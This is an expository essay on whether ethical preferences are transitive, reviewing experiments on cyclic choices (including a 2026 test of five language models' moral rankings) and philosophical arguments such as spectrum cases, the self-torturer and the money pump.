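
Most experiments on transitivity don't involve ethics. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose in a cycle. Each student saw each pair only once, and random choices would have produced about as many cycles. However, all 17 cycles ran in the same direction, whereas random choices would have produced cycles in both directions.

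The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the most influential study in 1969. He used five gambles in which better prizes came with lower chances of winning, and asked people to choose between each pair 20 times, with other questions in between so they wouldn't remember their answers. He thought some people ignored small differences in one feature and attended to large ones. The third doctor's rule works this way and produces cycles.

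Regenwetter and colleagues found that this evidence was weaker than commonly believed. Tversky had screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles. Six of the eight gave percentages outside the limits of the random utility model, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. A 1985 reanalysis had also found only one significant failure of the majority check. Regenwetter and colleagues also re-examined 107 sets of pooled answers, including May's. Twelve broke the limits, but only four did so significantly, no more than would be expected by chance.

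Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of answers. Two of these significantly violated the triangle inequality. They note that chance alone would produce about that many. But both came from the same student, and each had a p-value below 0.01, so this student may well have had cyclic preferences.

The same data show why cycle counts mislead. The two sets that failed contained 29 and 46 cycles, while 12 of the sets that passed contained more than 29. A student who made every choice by flipping a coin would average 50 cycles, and several students who passed came close to that. A pass can therefore mean that a person has orderly but changing preferences, or hardly any preferences among those gambles.

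Other data are more compatible with genuine cycles. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a commentary on a brain-imaging study of the same name, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalysed choices by 30 people. The original study had used a numerical index that classed 18 of them as intransitive. Brown and colleagues compared models directly and found that a transitive model fitted best for 14 people and a model that allows cycles fitted best for seven. The evidence for the other nine was too weak to decide.

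In 2018, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna used gambles designed to produce cyclical choices in anyone who picks whichever option is more likely to pay more. A set of such gambles could consist of three, each with three equally likely prizes.

| Gamble | Prizes | Beats | Chance of paying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | B | 5 in 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | C | 5 in 9 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | A | 5 in 9 |

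Butler and Pogrebna gave 11 such triples to 100 people and reported violations of both the majority check and the triangle inequality. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects that these tests can falsely indicate intransitivity or fail to detect it, for instance when participants differ in their true preferences. The true and error model assumes that each person has a true pattern of preferences, which may be cyclic, and sometimes makes errors. Asking the same questions twice in a session helps to distinguish real cycles from errors, because a person with a real cycle will tend to repeat all of it, whereas random errors rarely produce the same cycle twice.

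In the 60% case, whole patterns of answers can distinguish between two explanations that give identical percentages for single pairs. If the doctor keeps one ranking for an entire session, no session will contain a cycle. If the doctor holds the cycle and errs 40% of the time, 28% of sessions will contain one. This test only works if rankings last for a whole session, because a doctor whose ranking changes from question to question would also give cyclic answers in 28% of sessions.

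Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have used response times as further evidence of which choices reflect a real preference, and they too report that noise cannot explain every cycle. Researchers now disagree mainly about how common real cycles are. Most people's choices between gambles fit transitive rankings once the test allows for noise, but a minority's may not, particularly when researchers design the options to produce cycles.

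### Moral principles in conflict

Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test with moral judgements in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. They asked 28 people to compare violations of different moral principles. The principles came from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere share a small set of basic moral concerns. Wasson and colleagues, who used the same design, list seven: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. Wasson and colleagues also report that most of the 28 people treated violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad.

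All 28 people's answers were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. A version that allowed very little error did poorly. When the researchers compared the models, they found the most support for preferences that change but remain transitive.

This is encouraging for anyone building a transitive model of moral judgement, because seven options allow many cycles. They form 21 pairs, and of the roughly 2.1 million ways to pick a winner in every pair, only 5,040, or 0.24%, form a ranking. But "consistent with" means only that the researchers could not reject the model, and answers near 50% rarely allow a rejection. Twenty-eight people are also too few to rule out a small minority with real cycles. If one person in 20 had them, a sample of 28 would include no such people about a quarter of the time.

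The results fit partial orders as well as they fit complete rankings. Suppose a person has a partial order and picks at random when a pair is unranked. If the order covers few options, as with the first doctor, the person's choices will fit the weak utility model and the random utility model but fail the version with little error, as in the study. A person with a complete ranking who finds some pairs close would show the same pattern of choices.

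A survey that let people decline to choose could distinguish these two, but the study appears to have used forced choice. Its models are standard for questions with two possible answers, and the later study based on its design offered only two. Its results therefore concern whether people's choices fit transitive rankings, not how many of the pairs people would have ranked if they could have declined.

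### Soldiers and civilians

A much larger study, *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022), tested consistency without repeating any question. In 2016, the study's 1,745 participants, all American adults, read about a war that country A is certain to win. Bombing country B's civilians would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice, according to what they felt was morally right.

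Each participant judged 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved for each civilian killed. Fifteen scenarios allowed compromises. Participants then judged all 21 again with one change: either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. (About half saw the versions in the opposite order.)

The test uses the generalised axiom of revealed preference, a rule from economics. If someone picks one outcome when another was available, they reveal that they consider the first at least as good. The researchers also assume that saving more lives is better, other things equal. The axiom forbids any chain of these judgements that implies one outcome is both at least as good as another and worse than it.

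Two of the scenarios offered these outcomes, in millions of lives.

| Scenario | Civilians spared, soldiers saved |
|---|---|
| 7 million soldiers at risk, 3.5 saved per civilian | (2, 0), (1, 3) or (0, 7) |
| 6 million soldiers at risk, 2 saved per civilian | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4) or (0, 6) |

Suppose a participant spares all the civilians in the first scenario, choosing (2, 0), and saves all the soldiers in the second, choosing (0, 6). The first choice implies that (2, 0) is at least as good as (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6). The second implies that (0, 6) is at least as good as (2, 2), which is better than (2, 0). Each chosen outcome is therefore better than the other, which breaks the axiom. The participant refused to kill two civilians to save seven soldiers, but then sacrificed two civilians to save only four more soldiers.

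Between 71% and 78% of participants never violated the axiom, depending on the version of the story. A participant can violate it up to 152 times across the 21 scenarios, so Guzmán and colleagues compared the results with simulated participants. The figures below are for the version in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers took part willingly.

| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
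|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose any compromise | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: consistent apart from one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from what participants chose in that scenario | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |

The second row is the most informative. About a fifth of participants made the same extreme choice in every scenario, such as never killing a civilian, so they could not violate the axiom. Participants who compromised could easily have violated it, yet most never did. They were also more consistent than simulated people who made a single mistake.

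These figures are weaker evidence of transitivity than they appear, because the study involves only two goods, the lives of civilians and the lives of soldiers. The economist Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that when people choose between bundles of two goods along a straight line of trade-offs, choices that never contradict each other in pairs cannot contradict each other in longer chains. The study rounded its outcomes to whole millions, so this result holds only approximately, but testing for transitivity still adds almost nothing once participants pass the pairwise check. With three or more goods, people's choices can be consistent in every pair and still form a cycle. The war study is therefore good evidence that people can trade off two moral values consistently, but weak evidence about how they would handle three. The study of moral principles involved more values but far fewer people.

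Participants also had to choose one outcome from a set of two to seven. The study describes no option to decline or to call two outcomes equally right, so a person who could not rank civilians against soldiers could still pass the test by following a simple rule, such as always sparing civilians.

Guzmán and colleagues estimated how much weight participants gave to civilians in each version of the story, on a scale where 0.5 means civilians and soldiers count equally. The weight was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. About 78% of participants changed some judgements between versions, yet most of these people were perfectly consistent within each version. A researcher who merged the answers across versions would find contradictions that the participants never made.

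The psychologist Joshua Greene disputed what the study implies about the mental processes behind moral judgement, pointing out that his own theory allows compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that the important finding was that the compromises were consistent, which Greene had not disputed.

### How pooling creates and hides cycles

Merging answers can hide a cycle or create one. Suppose three doctors each have a consistent ranking. The first ranks Amara, Bruno, Celia, the second Bruno, Celia, Amara, and the third Celia, Amara, Bruno. Two of the three put Amara above Bruno, two put Bruno above Celia, and two put Celia above Amara, so their pooled answers form a majority cycle although none of the doctors has one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which can also arise when a majority of one person's values decides each comparison. It also explains the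 cycle of the adviser who taught in three buildings, whose answers were merged across days.

Pooling can also hide cycles. If one doctor's judgements run in a cycle and another's run in the opposite cycle, each patient in a pair is preferred in half of the pooled comparisons. Those percentages fit the random utility model, even though neither doctor's judgements form a ranking.

Averaging several sets of answers can hide a failure of the random utility model but cannot create one. Wasson and colleagues point out that if each set fits a mixture of rankings, their average does too, because a mixture of mixtures is still a mixture. In the majority check, however, averaging can create cycles as well as remove them.

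Wasson and colleagues demonstrated the effect with five language models, tested between January and April 2026. Each question described two violations, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse, and asked which was morally worse. The seven principles gave 21 pairs. The researchers used six groups of stories, from most to least serious, and asked every question in both orders, giving 12 sets of answers per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer instead of asking repeatedly.

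Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking by majority, eight fitted a single ranking at the 90% level, and 13 fitted the random utility model. The researchers then averaged each model's 12 sets and repeated the tests.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking at 90%, out of 12 | Sets that fit random utility, out of 12 | Does the average fit random utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
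| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 0 | No |

Gemini is the clearest case, since none of its 12 sets fitted a mixture of rankings but their average did. The four models whose averages passed also seemed to agree with one another and with most people, since all four put physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any of the model's individual sets.

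Swapping the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of stories, Grok treated violations of physical care as the worst in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Averaging over the two answer orders is a sensible way to cancel a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but averaging over different stories is more doubtful. A model's answers, like a person's, could reasonably rank cruelty as worse than disloyalty in one case and not in another. The study did both kinds of averaging together, so we can't tell how much of the apparent order in the judgements came from each. The common ranking may also reflect the stories themselves, since human raters had judged the physical-care violation more serious than the loyalty violation in every group.

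The results of 28 out of 28 people and 13 out of 60 sets do not show that people are transitive and language models are not. Researchers must estimate people's percentages from a limited number of answers, so they reject a model only if the data miss it by more than chance would explain. The language models' probabilities were exact, so their test had no such margin. Wasson and colleagues also cite the human study as one that pools answers across items, which can only make the random utility model easier to pass. And 36 sets out of 60 is far above the 0.24% that random majorities would produce, so the language models' answers were inconsistent but not arbitrary. All five language models answered without reasoning first, and newer ones have since replaced them.

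### Tests that allow "can't say"

Forced choice makes people rank the two options in every pair, so it cannot test transitivity separately from the assumption that they always prefer one option. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using forced choice to test transitivity and let people express indifference.

A tie option creates its own problem if people also use it when they are undecided. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* examined how 94 university students ranked their motives. The researchers told students to choose "equally important" if the motives were equal and they really could not decide. About 60% of the students had no violations. Of the 27 possible patterns of answers for three motives, the researchers counted 14 as intransitive. Eight of these are the broken chains and cycles that a partial order excludes. In the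 other six, the student ranks one pair and answers "equally important" for the other two. If students used "equally important" to mean "can't decide", those six patterns are valid partial orders, and the researchers counted some transitive students as intransitive.

When people can also answer "can't say", the triangle inequality becomes a test of the partial-order model itself. Regenwetter and colleagues note that the inequality holds for mixtures of any transitive preferences, including incomplete ones. A "can't say" answer counts towards neither side, so P(AC) and P(CA) no longer have to add up to 1.

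Suppose a doctor ranks Amara over Bruno 90% of the time and Bruno over Celia 90% of the time, giving the opposite ranking otherwise. Asked about Amara and Celia, the doctor answers "Amara" 60% of the time and "can't say" 40%. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no mixture of partial orders fits, even though the doctor never ranks Celia above Amara. If the doctor had to choose, the "can't say" answers might split evenly between the two patients. Amara would then win 80% of the time, the sum would be exactly 1, and the doctor would pass the test.

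This kind of test needs more data than a typical survey collects. Even if a doctor always picks a patient, six answers to each of three questions can detect only a very stable cycle, because at least 16 of the 18 answers would have to fit it to make chance an unlikely explanation. If the survey contains many groups of three, some will look cyclic by accident, so the threshold must be even higher. Researchers can ask about every pair a few times, pick out the groups that look cyclic or contain a broken chain, and then ask about those groups again in new sessions. Only the new answers should count in the test, because the researchers chose the groups for looking intransitive in the old ones.

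## Deciding whether a cycle of ethical judgements is a mistake

Suppose a doctor answers the same three questions in session after session, and always says that Bruno should get the kidney before Amara, Celia before Bruno, and Amara before Celia. Carelessness doesn't explain such a consistent cycle, so anyone who wants to fit a partial order has to decide whether the doctor is wrong about something. If "ethically better" is transitive, at least one of the three judgements is false. If it isn't, all three could be true, and correcting one could replace a true judgement with a false one.

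Most philosophers believe that "better" is transitive. The best-known arguments against this come from Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, and most of their examples are about pain.

### Nine headaches

Rachels (1998) describes nine headaches in *Hedonic Value*. The first is an excruciating migraine, each later one is somewhat milder than the one before, and the last is barely worse than being unconscious.

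| Headache | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 min | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min | 90 min | 3 h | 6 h | 12 h | 24 h |

The argument, which philosophers call a spectrum argument, has five steps:

1. Headache 2 is worse than headache 1, because doubling the length outweighs a modest drop in intensity.
2. For the same reason, every later headache is worse than the one before it.
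3. If "worse than" is transitive, headache 9 is therefore worse than headache 1.
4. But a day of very mild pain is not worse than five minutes of agony.
5. So "worse than" is not transitive, and neither is "better than".

To keep other factors out of the comparison, Rachels assumes that the person spends the rest of the day unconscious in every case, so a shorter headache doesn't mean an earlier return to normal life, and that nobody dreads the pain still to come. Most of the migraine sufferers Rachels asked preferred the day-long headache. If that headache is better than the five-minute one, and not merely no worse, the nine headaches form a cycle.

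A longer series of lives starts with one that contains a year of agony. Each of the next 25 lives contains slightly milder pain that lasts 100 times as long, so the last contains 10⁵⁰ years of very mild pain. Temkin's version starts with two years of torture, doubles the length each time, and ends with a hangnail that hurts for thousands of years.

The short and long series have opposite weaknesses. Suppose a headache's badness is its badness per minute multiplied by its length. Headache 9 lasts 288 times as long as headache 1, so the five minutes of headache 1 can be at least as bad only if each is at least 288 times as bad as a minute of headache 9. Over eight steps, the badness per minute would have to fall by about half each time, and "somewhat milder" could easily describe a fall that large. Wherever the badness per minute falls by the same factor as the length grows, or more, the next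 headache is no worse than the last, and the series is broken.

At some step in the long series, the badness per minute would have to fall by at least 99%, which is not slight. However, nobody can imagine 10⁵⁰ years of anything. Rachels accepts that this is the best reply to the long series and considers the headaches the stronger example.

Rachels also considers an argument that enough mild pain must be worse than agony. It starts from the claim that a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony. A year contains about 10.5 million three-second periods, so if the badness of a long pain is the sum of the badness of its parts, 10.5 trillion years of mild pain are worse than a year of agony. Rachels accepts a version of the adding-up premise but rejects the starting comparison, on the grounds that it is too hard to decide by intuition and that the other claims have independent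 support.

### The self-torturer

In the earlier coffee example, a drinker could not taste one extra grain of sugar and so had no preference between neighbouring cups. Adding a small reward for each grain would turn this into a cycle. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes such a case. A man wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, controlled by a dial numbered 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns it up by one, he gets $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher one. At 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would happily return all $10 million to switch the device off.

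One reply is that two settings can feel different even if he can't tell them apart directly. "Feels exactly the same as" is transitive, so if 0 and 1,000 feel different, at least one pair of neighbouring settings must too. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that people can detect such differences indirectly. A drinker who can't distinguish one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, can still tell that one lump differs from two if he notices a difference between one and three but not between two and three.

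If the man can put a price on pain, his preferences also contradict each other in money terms. He would gladly pay $10 million to undo 1,000 steps, so the average step costs him more than the $10,000 he receives, and at least one step must be a bad deal. He can't say which one, and each step seems to bring him money for no extra pain.

Quinn thought rationality meant serving one's preferences, so his solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, rather than change his preferences. The case is therefore more useful as a warning about choice than as evidence that "ethically better" is intransitive. A hospital that cuts the time nurses spend with each patient by one second a week could make the same mistake. The headache case is harder to dismiss, because the person can feel every difference in intensity.

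### Value that depends on the comparison

Temkin explains how "better" could fail to be transitive. He proposes that value is essentially comparative, meaning that what matters in comparing two outcomes can depend on which two they are. This would replace what he calls the internal aspects view, on which how good an outcome is depends only on that outcome, and comparing two outcomes means comparing how good each one is. On Temkin's proposal, length matters most between headaches that differ only slightly in intensity, but intensity matters most between five minutes of agony and a day of mild pain. Rachels similarly thinks that differences in intensity always count, but count for much more once they are large enough.

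This is close to the kidney doctor's rule, which ranks two patients by time waited when their gains differ by less than five years, and by the gains otherwise. On Temkin's view, the rule might reflect something real, because a large difference in years of life could change which considerations are relevant.

But comparison-dependent value doesn't have to produce cycles. Suppose another doctor always gives the kidney to the patient who would gain more years, and considers time waited only if the gains are exactly equal. Whether waiting matters still depends on which two patients the doctor is comparing, yet the ranking is transitive. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that Temkin's view gives very limited support to intransitivity. The first doctor would need a further reason to think that the relevant considerations change in a way that produces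 a cycle.

*In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (Horta, 2014) defends the view Temkin rejects. According to Horta, Temkin's examples may instead give us reason to doubt that there are objective facts about value. The examples would then show something about people's attitudes, which a descriptive model still needs to record.

### Whether the word "better" settles it

Like Dorr and colleagues, John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the logic of comparatives such as "taller" and "better". If so, the nine headaches can't be a counterexample to transitivity. Broome would give up the claim that no amount of mild pain is as bad as agony.

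Temkin replies that even if one sense of "better than" is transitive by definition, another important relation between outcomes might not be. Rachels compares transitivity to the old idea of a single universal time. Ordinary speakers may have built that idea into words such as "earlier", but physicists abandoned it when the evidence contradicted it.

These replies make Broome's argument less useful to a model-builder. If he is right, the kidney doctor's three judgements about which patient is "better" can't all be true. But the doctor could restate them as judgements about which of two patients there is more reason to choose, and we would then need an argument about reasons, not about the meaning of "better", to show that the cycle is a mistake. We also can't work out from the meaning of "better" which of the three original judgements is false.

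### Small differences and faulty reasoning

Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected on logical grounds that even if every pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts much longer, a series of such steps might never reach mild pain. Suppose agony has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail 10. If the steps reduce the intensity by 45, then 22.5, then 11.25, halving each time, the total reduction approaches 90 but doesn't reach it in any finite number of steps, as in Zeno's paradox, where Achilles keeps halving his distance from a tortoise.

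Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* shows how to repair the argument. Rachels and Temkin can say that one fixed reduction is small enough at every level of pain. They can also point out that people can distinguish only a limited number of intensities, or describe a finite series, as Rachels does with the headaches. The objection therefore succeeds only against a careless statement of the argument.

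A more serious objection concerns how people reach these judgements, which Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample to the acyclicity*, attributes partly to similarity-based decision-making. People who use this shortcut ignore a feature on which two options are similar and decide by one on which the options clearly differ. Neighbouring headaches have similar intensities, so people decide by length. The first and last headaches differ greatly in both intensity and length, so people can no longer ignore intensity and instead give it priority. The shortcut works well for single choices, but people who use it across a series ignore eight reductions in pain that together take someone from agony to almost no pain.

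Voorhoeve also draws on psychologists' finding that people rate a past episode of pain mostly by its worst and final moments, and hardly at all by its length. This could explain why migraine sufferers preferred a day of mild pain to five minutes of agony, since someone who neglects length compares only intensity. The people with the most relevant experience may therefore have a biased memory of it.

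An explanation of this kind doesn't prove that a judgement is false. Someone could attend carefully to the difference in intensity between two neighbouring headaches and still conclude that doubling the length is worse. The kidney doctor's cycle is more suspect, because the doctor explicitly ignores differences below the five-year cut-off. The doctor disregards four years of Amara's life when comparing her with Bruno, and three years of Bruno's when comparing him with Celia, but ranks Amara above Celia because those differences add up to seven years.

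### Mixing good and bad

*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel, 2018) uses a spectrum argument against people who accept spectrum arguments. The spectrum consists of 26 possible lives that contain both pleasure and pain.

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 101 million years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | 50 million years, slightly stronger | 2 years, slightly weaker |
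| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, nearly ecstasy | 17 million years, nearly mild |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | 34 million years, mild |

At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, and the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. Anyone who thinks that each headache is worse than the one before should also think that each of these lives is worse than the one before. But the same person should prefer Z to A, because A contains agony and seems to them a bad life overall, while Z contains ecstasy and seems a good one.

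Nebel then adds a principle that does not refer to transitivity: anything worse than something bad is also bad. Life A is bad and B is worse, so B is bad. C is worse than B, so C is bad too, and so on to Z, which was supposed to be good. To keep all the comparisons, a defender of cycles must either reject the principle or deny that any of these lives is good or bad.

Nebel's main defence of the principle, and of a matching one for good things, appeals to reasons. Suppose that calling an outcome good means that we ought to want it, and calling a second outcome better means that we ought to prefer it to the first. If the second could be better than a good outcome without being good, it could be true that we ought to want the first and prefer the second to it, but not that we ought to want the second. Nebel doubts that anyone could even want the first and prefer the second to it without wanting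 the second.

Temkin could reply with an example in which someone's hair becomes slightly less evenly spread at each step while the total number of hairs rises a lot. Each head might seem hairier than the last, yet the final one could have a large bald spot and not count as hairy. Nebel answers that if the total amount of hair affects whether one head is hairier than another, it should also affect whether a head is hairy. He admits that he has no decisive argument for the principles, but they seem more secure than the comparisons in a 26-step series.

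The kidney doctor's cycle doesn't directly conflict with these principles, because giving the kidney to any of the three patients would be good. Nebel's argument is relevant to the cycle only because it casts doubt on the kind of reasoning that produces cycles. A model-builder can still use the principles as a further test by asking whether each option in a cycle is acceptable in itself. If some are and others aren't, the person making the judgements has a second contradiction to explain.

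### Putting a gap in the spectrum

Partial-order models seem able to handle the headache example, because they can leave a pair unranked. One headache may be neither better nor worse than the next, or there may be no definite answer. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, find that such replies block the argument, but that when the last option is far better than the first, the replies require "radical incommensurability" or an equally radical indeterminacy.

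The headaches show that trying to leave one pair unranked can reverse the person's judgement about it. Suppose someone judges headache 9 to be better than headache 1, and the model tries to leave only headaches 5 and 6 unranked. The model still ranks 6 above 7, 7 above 8, 8 above 9, 9 above 1, 1 above 2, and so on down to 5. By transitivity, it must also rank 6 above 5, although the person judged 5 to be better than 6.

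The model must therefore drop at least two steps. The smallest change is to drop both steps next to one headache, such as the comparisons of headache 5 with 4 and with 6. The other eight then form a single ranking, from best to worst: 6, 7, 8, 9, 1, 2, 3, 4. If headache 5 were better than any of these, it would also be better than headache 4, and if it were worse than any of them, it would also be worse than headache 6. Either result would reverse one of the dropped judgements instead of leaving it open, so headache 5 must be unranked against all eight.

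Ninety minutes of dreadful pain would then be incomparable with both five minutes of agony and a day of mild pain, even though the person thinks the day of mild pain is much better than the agony. Incomparability is more plausible when the options serve different values, such as a flood barrier and an archive, than when both are headaches. The person's judgements also give no reason to put the gap at headache 5 rather than at another headache, so the model-builder would have to choose where to put it.

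A smaller repair is enough if the person thinks only that headache 9 is *not worse* than headache 1, and the model leaves those two unranked. The model can then give up a single step, such as the ranking of headache 5 against headache 6. But it must also leave every headache before that gap unranked against every headache after it, which in this example is 20 of the 36 pairs.

Nebel doubts that parity, the proposed fourth relation between comparable options, could solve the problem. In his series of lives, A is bad, and B is either worse than A or on a par with it. If a bad life is always worse than a comparable life that isn't bad, B must be bad too, and repeating this reasoning along the series again implies that Z is bad. The argument would not apply if A and B were truly incomparable, because the principle covers only comparable lives, but that is hard to believe of two nearly identical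 lives.

### A vague boundary

Vagueness better explains why every step looks convincing. Suppose there are eight acceptable ways to make "worse" precise. Each gives a complete, transitive ranking that rejects a different one of the eight steps but keeps the other seven and the judgement that headache 9 is better than headache 1. Every step is then correct on seven of the eight rankings, which may be why each is so hard to deny, but no ranking makes all eight correct.

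Rachels objects that spectrum arguments are unlike puzzles about vague words. Losing one hair makes no difference to whether someone is bald, but each step in the headache series makes a noticeable difference. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, accepts that the two kinds of argument have different forms but argues that at least some spectrum arguments still arise from vagueness. Nebel suggests how this might happen when whether a word applies depends on several features. A slight rise in blood sugar doesn't seem to make a healthy person unhealthy, especially if their blood pressure improves a lot as well. Yet after enough such changes, the person will have dangerously high blood sugar and no longer be healthy.

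This explanation preserves transitivity, but a partial order records it poorly. If the model includes only comparisons that hold on all eight versions, it ranks headache 9 above headache 1 and leaves the other 35 pairs unranked. It omits every step, although each is correct on seven of the eight versions. Storing all eight rankings would keep this information.

### The money pump

Defenders of transitivity also argue that cyclic preferences leave people open to exploitation. Gustafsson gives the example of an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts.

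| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because a more prestigious post is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefers C to A because the difference in pay is larger. These preferences have the same structure as the kidney doctor's rule. The academic starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 for each of three swaps: A for C, C for B, and B for A. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

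Foresight defeats this scheme. An academic who knows that exactly three offers are coming can see that accepting B will lead to the last swap and a return to A with $60 gone. The academic prefers to keep C, so the trading stops after one payment of $20, for a contract that seems better than the original.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The academic again starts with A and knows everything in advance. The dean first offers to end the negotiation for $20, leaving the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge. If the academic refuses that too, the dean offers to swap A for C. We can predict the academic's choices by working backwards from the last offer.

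| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Academic's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, after the last offer | Accept |
| First: pay $20 and keep A | A, minus $20 | B, after the second offer | Accept |

The academic pays $20 for a contract they could have had for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the cost exceeds $1 million, as long as small bonuses don't change the person's preferences.

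An earlier scheme in Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* also worked against people who plan ahead, by having the exploiter persist after a refusal. But it assumed that people would still trust themselves to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) set out to avoid this assumption in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In Gustafsson's version, the academic's predicted choice at each point ends the negotiation, so the argument assumes rational choices only from someone who has been rational so far.

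Several other assumptions remain:

- The academic's preferences stay the same throughout, and the preference for A over B is strong enough to survive a payment of $20.
- At each point, the academic considers only the options that are still available, and gives no weight to past offers or earlier plans.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in any possible situation, however unlikely.

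Quinn's solution to the self-torturer conflicts with the second of these, because it requires the man to follow an earlier plan even when he would now prefer one more step. An academic who planned to refuse every offer and kept to the plan would not lose any money. Gustafsson argues that this defence runs into problems when spelled out in detail. At the last offer, the academic would have to turn down C despite preferring it to A, only to keep to a plan that no longer serves a purpose.

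The last assumption makes the argument much more general than a warning about swindlers. Gustafsson claims that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on whether they happen to meet the dean. He doesn't claim that such schemes are common or that people with cyclic preferences do badly in practice.

### Choosing and judging

Even if the money pump argument succeeds, it shows only that certain preferences are irrational. Concluding that "better" is transitive requires the further premise that a rational person always prefers what is better. Rachels denies this premise, arguing that if three options form a cycle and all are available, a rational person might refuse to swap one option for another that they know is better, because accepting would lead to exploitation. Temkin may find this reply harder to use because, according to Nebel, he takes "better" to mean what one would have most reason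 to prefer, which ties value closely to rational preference.

Which headache to choose from all nine is another, separate question. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that the question of which option in a spectrum is best overall has several possible answers, none of which depends on whether "better" is transitive.

The money pump also supports only part of what a partial-order model assumes, because it applies only to cycles and a partial order excludes broken chains as well. EJT points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Gustafsson's further argument for full transitivity assumes complete preferences, which someone with a broken chain doesn't have. Gustafsson's argument against cycles therefore rules out only two of the eight patterns that a partial order excludes for three patients.

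An argument about value itself doesn't depend on trading. Suppose each of three hospitals has one kidney and three patients exactly like Amara, Bruno and Celia. The kidney doctor compares two plans.

| Hospital | First plan | Second plan | The doctor's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Bruno | Amara | Second plan is worse |
| South | Celia | Bruno | Second plan is worse |
| West | Amara | Celia | Second plan is worse |

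The doctor judges the second plan to be worse at every hospital. Yet both plans help one patient of each kind, and it doesn't matter which hospital treats which. The doctor must either accept that a plan can be worse everywhere without being worse overall, or say that one of two plans with the same mix of patients is better. A follower of Temkin could accept the first option, arguing that new considerations become relevant when we compare whole plans. But the cycle is then a problem for anyone who wants ethical judgements about single cases to guide policy.

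Together, the arguments make it more likely than not that any given cycle contains a false judgement. Broome's argument applies broadly but depends on the meaning of a word, Voorhoeve plausibly explains how the error arises, and the hospital example shows what we would have to accept if we denied that there is an error. But none of them shows which judgement is false. Broome would give up the comparison between the ends of the spectrum, while those who appeal to incomparability or vagueness would give up a step in the middle.

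### When to correct a cycle

Before treating a cycle as an error, a model-builder should check that the options stayed the same from one question to the next. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing a climb would be cowardly. "Staying at home" covers two options, one cowardly and one not, and once the model separates them there is no cycle. In the kidney case, a doctor might think that passing over Celia is worse when the hospital has already promised her the next kidney. If only one of the questions mentioned the promise, the doctor's judgements may be consistent and the model's description of the options may be incomplete.

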